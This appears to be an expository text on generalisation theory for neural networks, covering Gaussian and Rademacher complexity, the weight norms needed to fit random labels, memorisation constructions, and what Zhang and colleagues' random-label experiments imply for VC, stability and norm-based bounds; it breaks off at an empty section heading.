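A bound on Gaussian or Rademacher complexity does not imply a bound on VC dimension. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin construct a class of two-layer networks with one adjustable weight and replace the ReLU with $\max\{z+\alpha\sin z,0\}$, which differs from it by at most $\alpha$. This changes the complexity of the real-valued functions by at most $2\alpha$, but for any $\alpha>0$ it raises the VC dimension of their signs from a small constant to infinity, because the sign of a sine wave does not depend on its amplitude.

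Gaussian width is closely related to Gaussian complexity, and the two names are sometimes used interchangeably. The width of a set $T$ of vectors is $w(T)=\mathbb E\,\sup_{t\in T}\langle g,t\rangle$, where $g$ is a vector of independent standard Gaussians. It measures how far the set reaches, on average, in a random direction. The empirical Gaussian complexity of a function class is the width of the set of vectors $(f(x_1),\dots,f(x_n))$, one for each function $f$ in the class, divided by $n$. Width is also defined for sets of vectors that don't come from functions on a sample, such as a set of weights. The Euclidean ball of radius 1 in 10,000 dimensions has a width of about 100, while the $\ell_1$ ball of the same radius has a width of only about 4.

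For linear functions $\langle w,x\rangle$ with $w$ in a set $K$, and inputs with independent standard Gaussian coordinates, Gaussian complexity and Gaussian width satisfy $\mathcal G_n(F)\approx w(K)/\sqrt n$. This holds because $\sum_i g_ix_i$ is distributed as a standard Gaussian vector scaled by the length of the noise vector $(g_1,\dots,g_n)$, which is about $\sqrt n$. The sharpest known bounds for linear functions that interpolate noise use widths of this kind.

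### Estimating complexity from one draw

The definition averages over all possible noise, but a single draw usually gives a close estimate when $n$ is large. If the functions lie between $-1$ and 1, changing one input and its random sign changes the supremum by at most $2/n$. By McDiarmid's inequality, the probability that a single draw differs from the expected Rademacher complexity by $t$ or more is then at most $2e^{-nt^2/2}$, which is Bartlett and Mendelson's result in the convention used here. With 10,000 examples, one draw is within about 0.027 of the expected complexity at least 95% of the time.

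The supremum is the hard part to compute. It has an explicit formula for linear functions with bounded norm. For $\pm1$ classifiers, computing it means finding the lowest possible error on randomly labelled data. This is NP-hard even for linear classifiers, so no known efficient method works in every case. If some linear classifier labels all the data correctly, linear programming finds one efficiently. For neural networks, however, Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin note that several natural versions of the problem remain NP-hard even when a perfect fit exists.

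One can train a network on random labels by gradient descent and measure how far the error falls. The function that training finds belongs to the class, so its average product with the noise is a lower bound on the supremum. A good fit therefore proves that the complexity is high, but a poor fit does not prove that it is low, because gradient descent may have missed a better function. This means that training cannot provide the upper bound on complexity that a generalisation bound requires.

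Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, likewise say that computing the complexity exactly is infeasible for deep networks, and use accuracy on random labels as a proxy. They train an image classifier on its true labels and attach an extra output layer that tries to predict a random label for each training image from the network's internal features. On the ImageNet collection of photographs, this layer reached about 70% accuracy. In another network, common methods of limiting overfitting, such as weight decay (which penalises large weights), lowered this accuracy. It is a useful measure of how much one trained network has memorised, but it does not bound the complexity of the class, because the features come from a single run on the true labels.

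An upper bound has to be proved. Bartlett and Mendelson avoid maximising over a large class directly by expressing it in terms of simpler classes whose suprema are easy to calculate. A two-layer network is a weighted sum of ReLUs of linear functions, so its bound starts from the calculation for linear functions. Contraction then handles the ReLU, and convex hulls and scaling handle the weighted sum.

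## How large the weights must be to fit random labels

Suppose the labels are pure noise, $y_i=\tau g_i$, where the $g_i$ are independent standard Gaussian variables unrelated to the inputs and $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the noise. A network that fits these labels exactly has learned nothing useful for new examples. Gaussian complexity gives a lower bound on how large the weights must be for such a fit, because its definition uses the same Gaussian noise.

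### The noise-fitting condition

Let $F$ be a class that can interpolate the noise, so that for almost every draw of $g_1,\dots,g_n$ it contains a function with $f(x_i)=\tau g_i$ for all $i$. Put this function into the definition of Gaussian complexity. The supremum is at least as large as the value for any one function, and therefore

$$\sup_{f\in F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n g_if(x_i)\;\ge\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n g_i\cdot\tau g_i\;=\;\tau\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n g_i^2.$$

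The average of the $g_i^2$ has expected value 1, so $\widehat{\mathcal G}_n(F)\ge\tau$. Montanari and Urbani start from this condition in their study of training on noise. The condition holds for any function class, because the argument doesn't use any property of networks. If the labels are random signs, the same substitution shows that the Rademacher complexity is at least 1.

Approximate fits also require complexity. If the squared training error is at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the average squared label, then by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the average product is at least $(1-\sqrt\epsilon)\,\tau$ times the average of the $g_i^2$. A class that can always remove three quarters of the squared error ($\epsilon = 1/4$) must therefore have complexity of at least $\tau/2$.

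A complexity above $\tau$ does not guarantee that the class can fit the noise. For example, the constant functions with values between $-B$ and $B$ have complexity about $0.80\,B/\sqrt n$, which is $1.6\tau$ for 10,000 examples and $B=200\tau$. Yet no constant function can fit two different labels. The complexity is high because $B$ is large, even though the functions correlate only very weakly with the noise.

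### When the complexity is far below the noise level

For any function $f$, the squared training error on pure noise is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(\tau g_i-f(x_i)\big)^2=\frac{\tau^2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n g_i^2-\frac{2\tau}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n g_if(x_i)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n f(x_i)^2.$$

The last term is never negative, so on average the lowest training error in the class is at least $\tau^2-2\tau\,\widehat{\mathcal G}_n(F)$. If the complexity is a hundredth of $\tau$, this average is at least 98% of the noise variance.

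This limits overfitting to the labels, but a small generalisation gap also requires the average of $f(x_i)^2$ on the sample to be close to its expected value, because the test error on noise is $\tau^2+\mathbb E f(x)^2$. For example, a class containing only one function $f$, which equals 1,000 on one input in a million and zero on all others, has zero complexity and $\mathbb E f(x)^2=1$. A sample of 10,000 inputs misses the rare input about 99% of the time, and then the training error is about $\tau^2$ while the test error is $\tau^2+1$.

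Bounded functions cannot do this. If every $f$ in the class lies between $-b$ and $b$, squaring has Lipschitz constant $2b$ on that range. Symmetrisation and contraction then bound the expected largest gap between the two averages of $f^2$ by $4b\,\mathrm{Rad}_n(F)$, which is at most about $5b\,\mathcal G_n(F)$. Adding the cross term from the display above, we get

$$\mathbb E\,\sup_{f\in F}\big(R(f)-\widehat R(f)\big)\le(2\tau+5.1\,b)\,\mathcal G_n(F).$$

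With $\tau=b=1$ and a complexity of 0.01, the average gap is at most 0.071, compared with a noise variance of 1. So low complexity implies a small gap under the squared loss if the functions are bounded or something else rules out rare large values.

### The complexity of a two-layer network

Consider now the two-layer network in the scaling that Montanari and Urbani use,

$$f(x)=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m a_j\,\sigma(\langle w_j,x\rangle),\qquad\|w_j\|_2=1,$$

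with inputs made of $d$ independent standard Gaussian coordinates, so that a typical input has norm $\sqrt d$. Let $A$ be an upper limit on $\|a\|_1/m$, the average absolute size of the output weights. The unit length of the $w_j$ is not a mere convenience. For a ReLU neuron, multiplying $w_j$ by 10 and dividing $a_j$ by 10 leaves the function unchanged, so a limit on the output weights alone would restrict nothing.

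As with the convex-hull rule, the first step is to exchange the order of the two sums. Let $Z(w)=\frac1n\sum_i g_i\,\sigma(\langle w,x_i\rangle)$ be the average product of the noise with a single neuron. Then

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n g_if(x_i)=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m a_jZ(w_j)\le\frac{\|a\|_1}{m}\,\max_j|Z(w_j)|\le A\,\sup_{\|w\|_2=1}|Z(w)|.$$

A network attains the right-hand side, or comes arbitrarily close to it, if all its neurons have the weight vector that best matches the noise. The Gaussian complexity of the whole class is therefore exactly $A$ times $\mathbb E\sup_w|Z(w)|$. At a fixed average output weight, it does not depend on the width $m$.

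The remaining calculation is for one neuron. Suppose the activation satisfies $\sigma(0)=0$, as the ReLU does, and $w$ ranges over all vectors with $\|w\|_2\le1$. Since $Z=0$ when $w=0$, $\sup Z$ and $\sup(-Z)$ are both nonnegative, so the larger of them, which is $\sup|Z|$, is at most their sum. The two suprema have the same expected value because the noise is symmetric, and hence $\mathbb E\sup|Z|\le2\,\mathbb E\sup Z$. Barron and Klusowski (2019) prove the same factor of 2 for weighted sums with signs, for both Gaussian and Rademacher noise, in *Complexity, Statistical Risk, and Metric Entropy of Deep Nets*.

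If the activation has Lipschitz constant $L$, contraction removes it at the cost of a factor $L$, and the linear calculation from the previous section finishes the job:

$$\mathbb E\sup_{\|w\|_2\le1}Z(w)\le L\,\mathbb E\sup_{\|w\|_2\le1}\Big\langle w,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n g_ix_i\Big\rangle\le L\sqrt{\frac dn}.$$

Altogether,

$$\mathcal G_n(F)\le 2L\,\frac{\|a\|_1}{m}\sqrt{\frac dn}$$

for all networks whose average output weight is at most the stated value. An activation with $\sigma(0)\neq0$ adds a term of order $A\,|\sigma(0)|/\sqrt n$, which is small beside the main term when $d$ is large.

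The upper bound has the right order because a network can compute a linear function. If half of its neurons have weight vector $w$ and output weight $A$, and the other half have $-w$ and $-A$, then the ReLU identity $\sigma(z)-\sigma(-z)=z$ gives $f(x)=\tfrac A2\langle w,x\rangle$. The complexity is therefore at least about $\tfrac A2\sqrt{d/n}$, a quarter of the upper bound.

*Approximation bounds for norm constrained deep neural networks* (Maiale, Trofimova and De Marinis, 2025) uses the same pair of neurons for networks whose weights have limited $\ell_1$ norms. Its upper and lower bounds are both proportional to the norm limit and to $1/\sqrt n$, but the ratio of the upper bound to the lower grows like $\sqrt{\ln d}$.

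Limiting the first layer by its $\ell_1$ norm changes how the bound depends on the dimension. Barron and Klusowski multiply the absolute values of the weights along each path from an input to the output and add up the products. For the network above, this path norm is $V=\frac1m\sum_j|a_j|\,\|w_j\|_1$. For inputs with coordinates between $-1$ and 1, their bound on the complexity is $V\sqrt{2\ln(8d)/n}$, which again does not depend on the width.

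To compare the two bounds, let $d=200$ and let every coordinate be $+1$ or $-1$, so the inputs have norm $\sqrt{200}$. The Euclidean bound for a ReLU network is then $28\,A/\sqrt n$. If every neuron depends on only one coordinate, $V=A$ and the path-norm bound is $3.8\,A/\sqrt n$. If every neuron spreads its weight evenly over all 200 coordinates, $V=14.1\,A$ and the path-norm bound rises to $54\,A/\sqrt n$. The path norm therefore gives the tighter bound when each neuron depends on few inputs.

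### The least weight size

Interpolating noise requires a complexity of at least $\tau$, and the network's complexity is at most $C\,(\|a\|_1/m)\sqrt{d/n}$ for a constant $C$ that depends on the activation. Combining the two gives

$$\frac{\|a\|_1}{m}\ge\frac{\tau}{C}\sqrt{\frac nd}.$$

Montanari and Urbani let the number of examples grow in proportion to the number of first-layer weights, $n=\alpha md$. The required average output weight is then $(\tau/C)\sqrt{\alpha m}$, which grows as the square root of the width $m$.

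If $C=1$, $\tau=0.6$, $d=200$ and $\alpha=0.3$, a network with 100 neurons must fit 6,000 examples, and the average size of its output weights must be at least $0.6\sqrt{30}\approx3.3$. With 400 neurons and 24,000 examples, the average must be at least $0.6\sqrt{120}\approx6.6$. For the ReLU, the derivation above proves the bound with $C=2$, which halves both numbers.

This increase comes entirely from the extra examples, not from the greater width. For 6,000 examples in 200 dimensions, the lower bound is 3.3 at every width. Equivalently, a network whose output weights have average size $A$ can fit at most about $(CA/\tau)^2d$ noisy labels. Doubling the weights at most quadruples this limit, and adding neurons does not raise it.

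Montanari and Urbani's calculations agree with this. They fix all output weights at 1, set $\tau=1$, and use approximate equations from statistical physics to follow gradient flow on the first layer. As the width grows, the largest number of noisy labels the network can fit approaches about $1.18\,d$. In 200 dimensions that is 236 labels, even for a network of 10,000 neurons with two million first-layer weights. If the output weights are trained too, whether they grow large enough to fit a larger sample depends on the starting weights and the training time.

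They also prove a guarantee in the other direction, for Gaussian inputs, the squared loss, and a bounded, Lipschitz activation. If $n=\alpha md$ and the average output weight is at most $A$, the gap between training and test error is at most of order $A^2/\sqrt m$, with a constant that depends on $\alpha$, the activation and the noise. To prove this, they write $f^2$ as a sum over pairs of neurons and factor out the output weights as $A^2$, which leaves the complexity of a product of two neurons. Because the activation is bounded, this product is still a Lipschitz function of two linear functions. The theorem does not cover the ReLU, which is unbounded.

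The guarantee is useful while $A$ is well below $m^{1/4}$, but fitting noise requires $A$ of order $\sqrt m$. For a network with 10,000 neurons, these sizes are 10 and 100, ignoring constants. Average output weights of 30 fall between them, so the network cannot interpolate noise, but the theorem does not show that its generalisation gap is small.

### Linear functions, where the answer is exact

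Let $x_1,\dots,x_n$ be perpendicular vectors of length 1 and let the labels be random signs $s_i$. The weight vector $w=\sum_i s_ix_i$ fits every label and has norm $\sqrt n$. Any other solution adds to $w$ a component perpendicular to all the inputs, so it is longer. The complexity $B/\sqrt n$ found earlier for linear functions with norm at most $B$ reaches 1 at $B=\sqrt n$, so the norm necessary to fit random labels is also sufficient in this example.

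If the labels come from a fixed linear function, $y_i=\langle w^*,x_i\rangle$, then $w^*$ itself fits them, and the smallest interpolating norm never exceeds $\|w^*\|_2$, however many examples there are. This contrast needs some care, because on perpendicular inputs such labels shrink as $n$ grows. Their squares add up to at most $\|w^*\|_2^2$, so they cannot all be $\pm1$ once $n$ exceeds that number. Gaussian inputs allow a fairer comparison. Let $d=200$ and $\|w^*\|_2=\tau$, which gives the true labels the same standard deviation as noise of level $\tau$. The typical (root-mean-square) norms of the smallest interpolating weight vector are then:

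| Examples | True linear labels | Pure noise |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | $0.32\,\tau$ | $0.33\,\tau$ |
| 100 | $0.71\,\tau$ | $1.0\,\tau$ |
| 190 | $0.97\,\tau$ | $4.6\,\tau$ |
| more than 200 | $\tau$ | no solution |

With 20 examples, fitting signal and fitting noise require nearly the same norm. The difference becomes large only when the number of examples approaches the dimension. Beyond 200 examples, no linear function fits the noise at any norm, although the complexity $B\sqrt{d/n}$ still exceeds $\tau$ for large enough $B$. Real labels usually mix signal with noise, and the weights must then be large enough to fit both.

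### Bartlett's theorem

Montanari and Urbani credit the two-layer bound to Bartlett, whose 1996 paper has a similar theorem with different assumptions and a different measure of complexity. A longer 1998 paper, *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks*, contains the full proofs.

The fat-shattering dimension is a version of the VC dimension for real-valued functions that requires each pattern of signs to be achieved with a margin. A class shatters a set of points $x_i$ at scale $\gamma$ if there are reference levels $r_i$ such that, for every pattern of signs, some function in the class is at least $\gamma$ above $r_i$ at each $x_i$ with sign $+1$ and at least $\gamma$ below $r_i$ at each $x_i$ with sign $-1$. The fat-shattering dimension at scale $\gamma$ is the size of the largest set that the class shatters at that scale.

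Bartlett considered networks of sigmoid units, meaning units with any bounded, Lipschitz activation. If the output weights of a two-layer network have $\ell_1$ norm at most $A$, its fat-shattering dimension is at most of order $A^2d/\gamma^2$, up to logarithmic factors. This bound holds for any number of hidden units and for inputs and hidden-unit weights of any size. If the weights of each hidden unit also have $\ell_1$ norm at most $A$ and no input coordinate exceeds $B$, the bound is of order $B^2A^6(\ln d)/\gamma^4$, which grows only logarithmically with the dimension.

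The proof uses a lemma that Barron attributed to Bernard Maurey. However many bounded functions are in a weighted average, a plain average of some $k$ of them approximates it with a mean squared error of order $1/k$. A network with a million units and small output weights is therefore close to one with few units, and Bartlett could count the clearly different functions that networks with few units produce.

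This gives an error bound for classifiers. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the test error rate is at most the fraction of training examples that are misclassified or have margin below $\gamma$, plus

$$\sqrt{\frac2n\Big(D\ln\frac{50en}{D}\,\log_2(1250n)+\ln\frac4\delta\Big)},$$

where $D$ is the fat-shattering dimension at scale $\gamma/16$. The constants are large. For 10,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, this term is 0.26 even when $D=1$. Bartlett's interest was in how the bound scales, and he saw in it a justification for weight decay and for stopping training early.

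The Gaussian version makes a different assumption about the activation. A bounded unit has a limited output however large its weights are, so Bartlett needed no limit on the first layer. The ReLU is unbounded, so the first layer must be limited too. The fat-shattering dimension, like the VC dimension, concerns the worst possible set of points rather than the actual inputs.

If a class shatters the $n$ inputs at scale $\gamma$, then for any signs $s_i$ it contains a function whose average product with them is at least $\gamma+\frac1n\sum_is_ir_i$. The second term averages to zero over random signs, so the Rademacher complexity is at least $\gamma$. For inputs of norm $\sqrt d$, the derivation above bounds that complexity by $2LA\sqrt{d/n}$ if $\sigma(0)=0$. The network can therefore shatter at most $4L^2A^2d/\gamma^2$ points, which is the order of Bartlett's bound without the logarithms.

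### Is the necessary size also sufficient?

With unlimited width, the smallest average output weight that fits given labels $y_1,\dots,y_n$ has an exact formula, which follows from the duality between a convex set and the half-spaces containing it:

$$A_{\min}(y)=\sup_{v\in\mathbb R^n}\frac{\sum_i v_iy_i}{\sup_{\|w\|_2=1}\big|\sum_iv_i\,\sigma(\langle w,x_i\rangle)\big|}.$$

The noise-fitting condition is the case $v=y$. The weights must be larger than this condition requires if some other $v$ aligns well with the labels but is hard for every neuron to match.

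In *Network size and weights size for memorization with two-layers neural networks* (2020), Bubeck, Eldan and colleagues show that the difference is small for random data, at least for approximate fits. They measure a network by its total weight $\sum_j|a_j|\sqrt{\|w_j\|_2^2+b_j^2}$, where $b_j$ is the neuron's offset, and take inputs of length 1. They use a single neuron and contraction, as above, to prove that for some data set with $\pm1$ labels, every network that removes at least half of the squared error has total weight at least $\sqrt n/(8L)$. Rescaling the inputs to length $\sqrt d$ turns $\sqrt n$ into the $\sqrt{n/d}$ of the previous formulas.

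Networks with few neurons can fit the same labels, but the known constructions need very large weights. Eric Baum showed in 1988 that about $n/d$ threshold neurons can memorise binary labels, and Bubeck and colleagues adapt the idea to ReLU neurons and real-valued labels. Their construction picks $d$ of the examples and passes a hyperplane through them. Four neurons can build a function that takes the right values on these examples and is zero outside a thin slab around the hyperplane. Repeating this for each group of $d$ examples takes about $4n/d$ neurons in total. The slab must be thin enough to miss all the other examples, so the function must rise and fall very steeply.

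For random data the total weight is of order $n^2/\sqrt d$. With 10,000 examples in 100 dimensions, and constants set to 1, the network has 400 neurons and a total weight of ten million, while the lower bound is of order 100.

A second construction uses pairs of neurons whose weight vectors differ by a tiny amount $\delta$. The difference between the outputs of each pair, divided by $\delta$, approximates the derivative of a neuron with respect to its weights, and sums of such derivatives can fit the labels. Dividing by $\delta$ makes the total weight at least of order $n\sqrt n$, or a million in the example.

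Bubeck and colleagues get close to the lower bound by adding one neuron at a time. Each new neuron correlates slightly with what the network has not yet fitted, and they add a small multiple of it to the network. To find the neuron, they perturb a random weight vector in a direction that depends on the labels. With a real perturbation, the higher-order terms of the Taylor expansion interfere unless the perturbation size $\delta$ is tiny. Averaging over complex perturbations of the same size cancels every term except the first, so the perturbation can be large and the output weight small. Finally, they replace the resulting polynomials with ReLU neurons.

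The resulting network has about $n/(d\epsilon)$ neurons and a total weight of order $\sqrt n$, up to logarithmic factors. It brings the average squared error down to $\epsilon$, with the error on each example capped at 1. The inputs must be nearly perpendicular to one another, as random vectors in high dimensions are.

This settles the order of magnitude for fitting most of the labels fairly well, but not for exact interpolation, because the bound on the total weight contains a factor $\ln(1/\epsilon)/\epsilon$ that grows without limit as $\epsilon$ goes to zero. For $n=d^2$, the bound on the number of neurons also contains a large logarithmic factor, $\ln n$ to at least the 56th power. The best evidence for exact fits is again Montanari and Urbani's approximate theory. It predicts that for $\alpha$ below 1, gradient flow interpolates noise of standard deviation 1 once the output weights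 exceed a certain multiple of $\sqrt m$. This multiple is less than 1 in wide networks.

### Limits that weight size does not capture

Large weights do not help if the network has too few neurons. The width does not affect the Gaussian complexity because identical neurons match noise as well on average as different ones do, but identical neurons cannot fit thousands of separate labels. *The Interpolation Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2020) shows that a two-layer network can fit at most on the order of $md\ln d$ labels, provided that the weights grow no faster than a power of $d$ and the margin shrinks no faster than an inverse power of $d$. Without such limits, a few neurons with a saw-shaped activation can memorise any number of labels to any fixed accuracy, though the construction is fragile.

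The interpolation threshold, the largest number of noisy labels that a network can fit exactly, is known more precisely for networks with a quadratic activation, $\sigma(z)=z^2$. In *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks*, Martin, Biroli and Bach (2026) calculate it for such networks with equal, positive output weights. The function then depends on the first-layer weights only through the $d\times d$ matrix $Z=\sum_jw_jw_j^\top$, and fitting the labels means solving $n$ linear equations for $Z$. The calculation uses methods from statistical physics and some simplifying assumptions, which they check by simulation.

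If the signal in the labels comes from a network of the same kind with very few neurons, the threshold is $n=d^2/4$ once the width reaches $d/2$, and adding more neurons does not raise it. This is half the roughly $d^2/2$ free entries of a symmetric $d\times d$ matrix, because $Z$ is a sum of squares and cannot have negative eigenvalues.

In 200 dimensions the threshold is 10,000 examples. Suppose there are 12,000, with purely random labels. If the squared first-layer weights add up to at most $B$, the Gaussian complexity is roughly $2B/\sqrt n$ in Martin and colleagues' scaling, so it exceeds $\tau$ once $B$ is above about $55\tau$. The noise-fitting condition then holds, but no choice of weights fits the labels, because the threshold limits the number of examples however large the weights are. The Gaussian complexity condition only sets a minimum norm for fitting noise, which applies at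 any width.

Different weights can produce the same function, so the lower bounds on the weights may depend on how the network is written down. A lower bound on the function's Lipschitz constant partly avoids this problem. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, proves that a two-layer ReLU network that fits noisy labels must have a Lipschitz constant of at least order $\sqrt{n/m}$, up to a logarithmic factor, however large its weights are. The theorem assumes random inputs of length about 1, and a network counts as fitting the labels if its squared training error is below the noise variance by a fixed amount. Sébastien Bubeck, Yuanzhi Li and Dheeraj Nagaraj had conjectured this bound, without the logarithmic factor, for all Lipschitz activations.

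The proof uses the fact that a ReLU neuron changes slope along a hyperplane. At a typical point of that hyperplane every other neuron is locally linear, so no other neuron can cancel the change. If the function has Lipschitz constant $K$, no change of slope can exceed $2K$. Any network that computes a function of moderate steepness can therefore be rewritten with moderate weights, however large its original weights were. The argument is specific to two layers, and Bubeck and Mark Sellke constructed three-layer networks with unbounded weights that violate the law.

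For fixed $n$, the steepness required to fit random labels falls with width, but the required total weight does not. With inputs of length $\sqrt d$, the required steepness is of order $\sqrt{n/(md)}$, which is constant when $n=0.3\,md$. Going from 100 neurons to 400 in the earlier example therefore doubles the output weights needed to fit noise but leaves the lower bound on steepness unchanged, apart from the logarithm.

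## What networks trained on random labels show about bounds

A network can fit noise only if its weights are large enough. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed that image classifiers used in practice can fit noise. They trained the networks on random labels, and the networks fitted them almost perfectly. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the standard generalisation bounds cannot explain why the same networks do well on true labels.

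### Fitting random labels

The method is a randomisation test, a standard tool in statistics. Researchers keep the training images, replace each label with one drawn at random from the possible labels, and train the same network with the same settings. The new labels carry no information about other images, so test accuracy cannot beat guessing. The network can still reach high training accuracy, but only by memorising the labels.

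Most of the experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes. Zhang and colleagues trained small versions of Inception and AlexNet, two convolutional networks (which apply the same small filters all over an image), and fully connected networks with one and three hidden layers of 512 neurons. These are their results without weight decay or data augmentation, which is training on randomly altered copies of the images:

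| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.8% | 100% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.1% | 99.8% |
| Three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.4% | 100% |
| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.5% | 99.3% |

All four networks also reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels. The generalisation gap on true labels was therefore 14 percentage points for Inception and 49 for the network with one hidden layer. On random labels the gap was about 90 points for every network, because a random guess among ten classes is wrong 90% of the time.

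Training on random labels worked with the original learning-rate schedule unchanged, although Zhang and colleagues had expected it to fail or slow down badly. The training error took longer to start falling, but then it fell quickly, and the total training time grew only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, the full-size Inception V3 network reached 95.2% training accuracy with random labels, again without any tuning, and 0.11% test accuracy.

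They also shuffled the pixels of each image in a different random order, or replaced the images with Gaussian noise, and the networks still fitted the training set. Training error started to fall sooner on these images than on real photographs with random labels, perhaps because noise images lie further apart than photographs of similar objects. In another series of experiments, they randomised only a fraction of the labels. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every fraction, but test error rose steadily towards 90% as the fraction grew, so the networks were still using the signal that remained.

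Common methods of limiting overfitting mostly did not stop the networks from fitting random labels. With weight decay, Inception and the network with three hidden layers still fitted all the random labels, and the one with a single hidden layer fitted 99.2% of them, but AlexNet failed to converge. On ImageNet, Inception V3 with both weight decay and dropout (which sets a random part of a layer's outputs to zero at each training step) still fitted 91.2%. *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022) describes these results as obtained without data augmentation, which is true of the main experiments. In an appendix, however, Zhang and colleagues trained Inception on randomly cropped, flipped and rotated images, and it fitted more than 99% of the random labels after longer training.

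With true labels, turning the same methods off lowered test accuracy but left it far above chance. Inception's accuracy fell from 89.1% to 85.8% on CIFAR-10 and more sharply, from 77.8% to 59.8%, on ImageNet, where guessing would give only 0.1%. Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisation helps but is neither necessary nor sufficient for a small generalisation gap.

### A small network that fits any labels

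The experiments show that gradient descent can find weights that fit random labels. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with $2n+d$ weights can fit any real-valued labels on any $n$ distinct inputs in $d$ dimensions.

Choose a vector $a$ for which the numbers $t_i=\langle a,x_i\rangle$ are all different, and number the inputs so that $t_1<t_2<\dots<t_n$. Then choose offsets that alternate with them, $b_1<t_1<b_2<t_2<\dots<b_n<t_n$, and let

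$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^n w_j\,\sigma(\langle a,x\rangle-b_j).$$

The $j$-th neuron outputs zero on the first $j-1$ inputs and a positive number on the $j$-th. We can therefore set $w_1$ to fit the first label, then $w_2$ to fit the second without changing the output on the first input, and so on. The network has $n$ output weights and $n$ offsets, and all the neurons share the $d$ entries of $a$, so it has $2n+d$ parameters. Zhang and colleagues cropped the CIFAR-10 images to 2,352 numbers each, which makes the total 102,352. The networks in the table have more than ten times as many parameters.

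The construction uses few weights, but they can be large. Suppose the inputs and $a$ have length 1, the labels are random signs, and the $t_i$ are evenly spaced between $-1$ and 1. The function must then change slope sharply between neighbouring inputs, and the absolute values of the output weights add up to about $n^2$. For 10,000 examples this is 100 million, whereas the lower bound of Bubeck and colleagues for such inputs is of order 100. The theorem is therefore relevant to bounds that count parameters but not to those that limit norms.

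### From random labels to vacuous bounds

If a bound on the generalisation gap depends only on the function class, the training algorithm, the inputs and the number of examples, it has the same value for true labels as for random ones. If the bound is also valid for every distribution, that value must be at least the gap on random labels, which is about 90 points on CIFAR-10. Training error on the true labels is zero, so the bound guarantees at best that the network does no worse than guessing.

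A single run with a large gap would not be conclusive, because any such bound can fail with a small probability $\delta$, but the gap was close to 90 points for every network. A bound of this kind also could not explain why the gap on true labels is 14 points for Inception and 49 for the network with one hidden layer, since the bound must be at least 90 for both.

*Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, a 2021 revision of the paper, turns the argument into a test for any proposed measure of generalisation. A measure with the same value on true and random labels fails, because it does not distinguish a case where learning is possible from one where it is not.

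*VC dimension.* Fitting one random labelling of $n$ inputs does not prove that a function class can produce all $2^n$ labellings. But if the labels are binary and training succeeds on more than half of the possible labellings, the VC dimension is at least $n/2$. This follows from the Sauer–Shelah lemma, which also gives the earlier count of $n^V+1$ labellings. With $n=50{,}000$ and $V=25{,}000$, the main term of the classical bound is about 660 percentage points.

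A good fit to random labels proves that the Rademacher complexity is high. If a network fits 99% of random binary labels, the complexity of its class is at least about 0.98, and so is the bound on the generalisation gap. With 50,000 examples, one random labelling is enough for a good estimate. Zhang and colleagues used ten classes, but they report that the same observations hold for related problems with two.

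*Uniform stability* is a property of the training algorithm, not the function class. An algorithm is uniformly stable with constant $\beta$ if replacing any one example in any training sample changes the returned function's loss on any example by at most $\beta$, on average over the algorithm's random choices.

Stability limits the gap for a simple reason. Let $z'$ be a new example, and let $S'$ be the sample $S$ with one randomly chosen example replaced by $z'$. The loss of $A(S)$ on $z'$ is then a test loss, since $z'$ is not in $S$, while the loss of $A(S')$ on $z'$ is a training loss. Averaging over samples gives

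$$\mathbb E\big[R(A(S))-\widehat R(A(S))\big]=\mathbb E\big[\ell(A(S),z')-\ell(A(S'),z')\big]\le\beta.$$

On random labels with ten classes, the left-hand side is about 0.9 for the zero-one loss, so $\beta$ is at least about 0.9. The definition covers every possible sample, so the same $\beta$ applies when the labels are true. Moritz Hardt, Benjamin Recht and Yoram Singer had earlier proved a stability bound for stochastic gradient descent that grows with the number of steps. For neural networks, it guarantees stability only for a few passes over the data. The random-label result shows that training is not uniformly stable after many passes, so this limit is not merely a weakness of the proof.

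A weaker notion of stability averages over samples from the actual distribution instead of taking the worst one, so it can differ between true and random labels. By the equality above, the average effect of adding an example to the training set equals the expected gap, so it is no easier to calculate than the gap. Zhang and colleagues note that researchers have found this notion difficult to use.

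### What the argument leaves open

The argument applies only to bounds that have the same value for true and random labels. A bound that depends on the trained network's weights or margins can be small after training on true labels and large after training on random labels. The argument also does not apply to bounds that assume some regularity in the labels, because they need not hold when the labels are random.

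The implications for complexity also depend on the function class. Zhang and colleagues did not explicitly limit the norm of the weights in most of their experiments. Suppose that networks trained on true labels have norm at most $B$, and that fitting random labels requires a norm well above $B$. The class of networks with norm at most $B$ then contains the networks trained on true labels but none that fit random labels, so the experiment implies nothing about the complexity of that class. Restricting the class to functions that gradient descent can reach does not by itself exclude functions that fit random labels, because gradient descent reaches those too.

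The runs with weight decay do not close this gap in the argument. The same penalty can lead to a larger norm on random labels than on true ones if the larger weights reduce the training loss enough. Inception also uses batch normalisation, which rescales the outputs of each layer. Shrinking a layer's weights therefore leaves the function almost unchanged, so limiting their size barely restricts what the network can compute. AlexNet's failure to converge is consistent with a norm limit that rules out memorisation, but it could also be a failure of optimisation.

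Zhang and colleagues recognised that their argument about VC and fat-shattering dimension does not apply to networks with further restrictions. They remarked that the norm bounds known in 2016 did not seem to explain their results either, but they reported no values of these bounds for their networks. They did measure norms for a simpler model, a linear function of features computed from the MNIST collection of handwritten digits. The smallest-norm interpolating solution had a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2%. When they first passed the images through a wavelet transform, the norm rose to 390 but the test error fell to 0.6%. A bound that depended on the norm alone would rank these two models in the wrong order.

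### What networks learn first

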